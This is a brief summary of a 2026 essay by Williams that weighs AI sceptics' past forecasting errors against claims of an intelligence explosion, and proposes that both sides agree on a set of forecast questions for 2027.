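Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each of the main claims about superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Sceptics have mostly underestimated what AI could do by 2026. Those errors don't show that AI progress speeds up further progress, and sceptics could still be right that this feedback loop is too weak for an intelligence explosion. To test which side forecasts better from here, both could agree now on a list of questions about 2027, with Narayanan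 and Kapoor choosing half.
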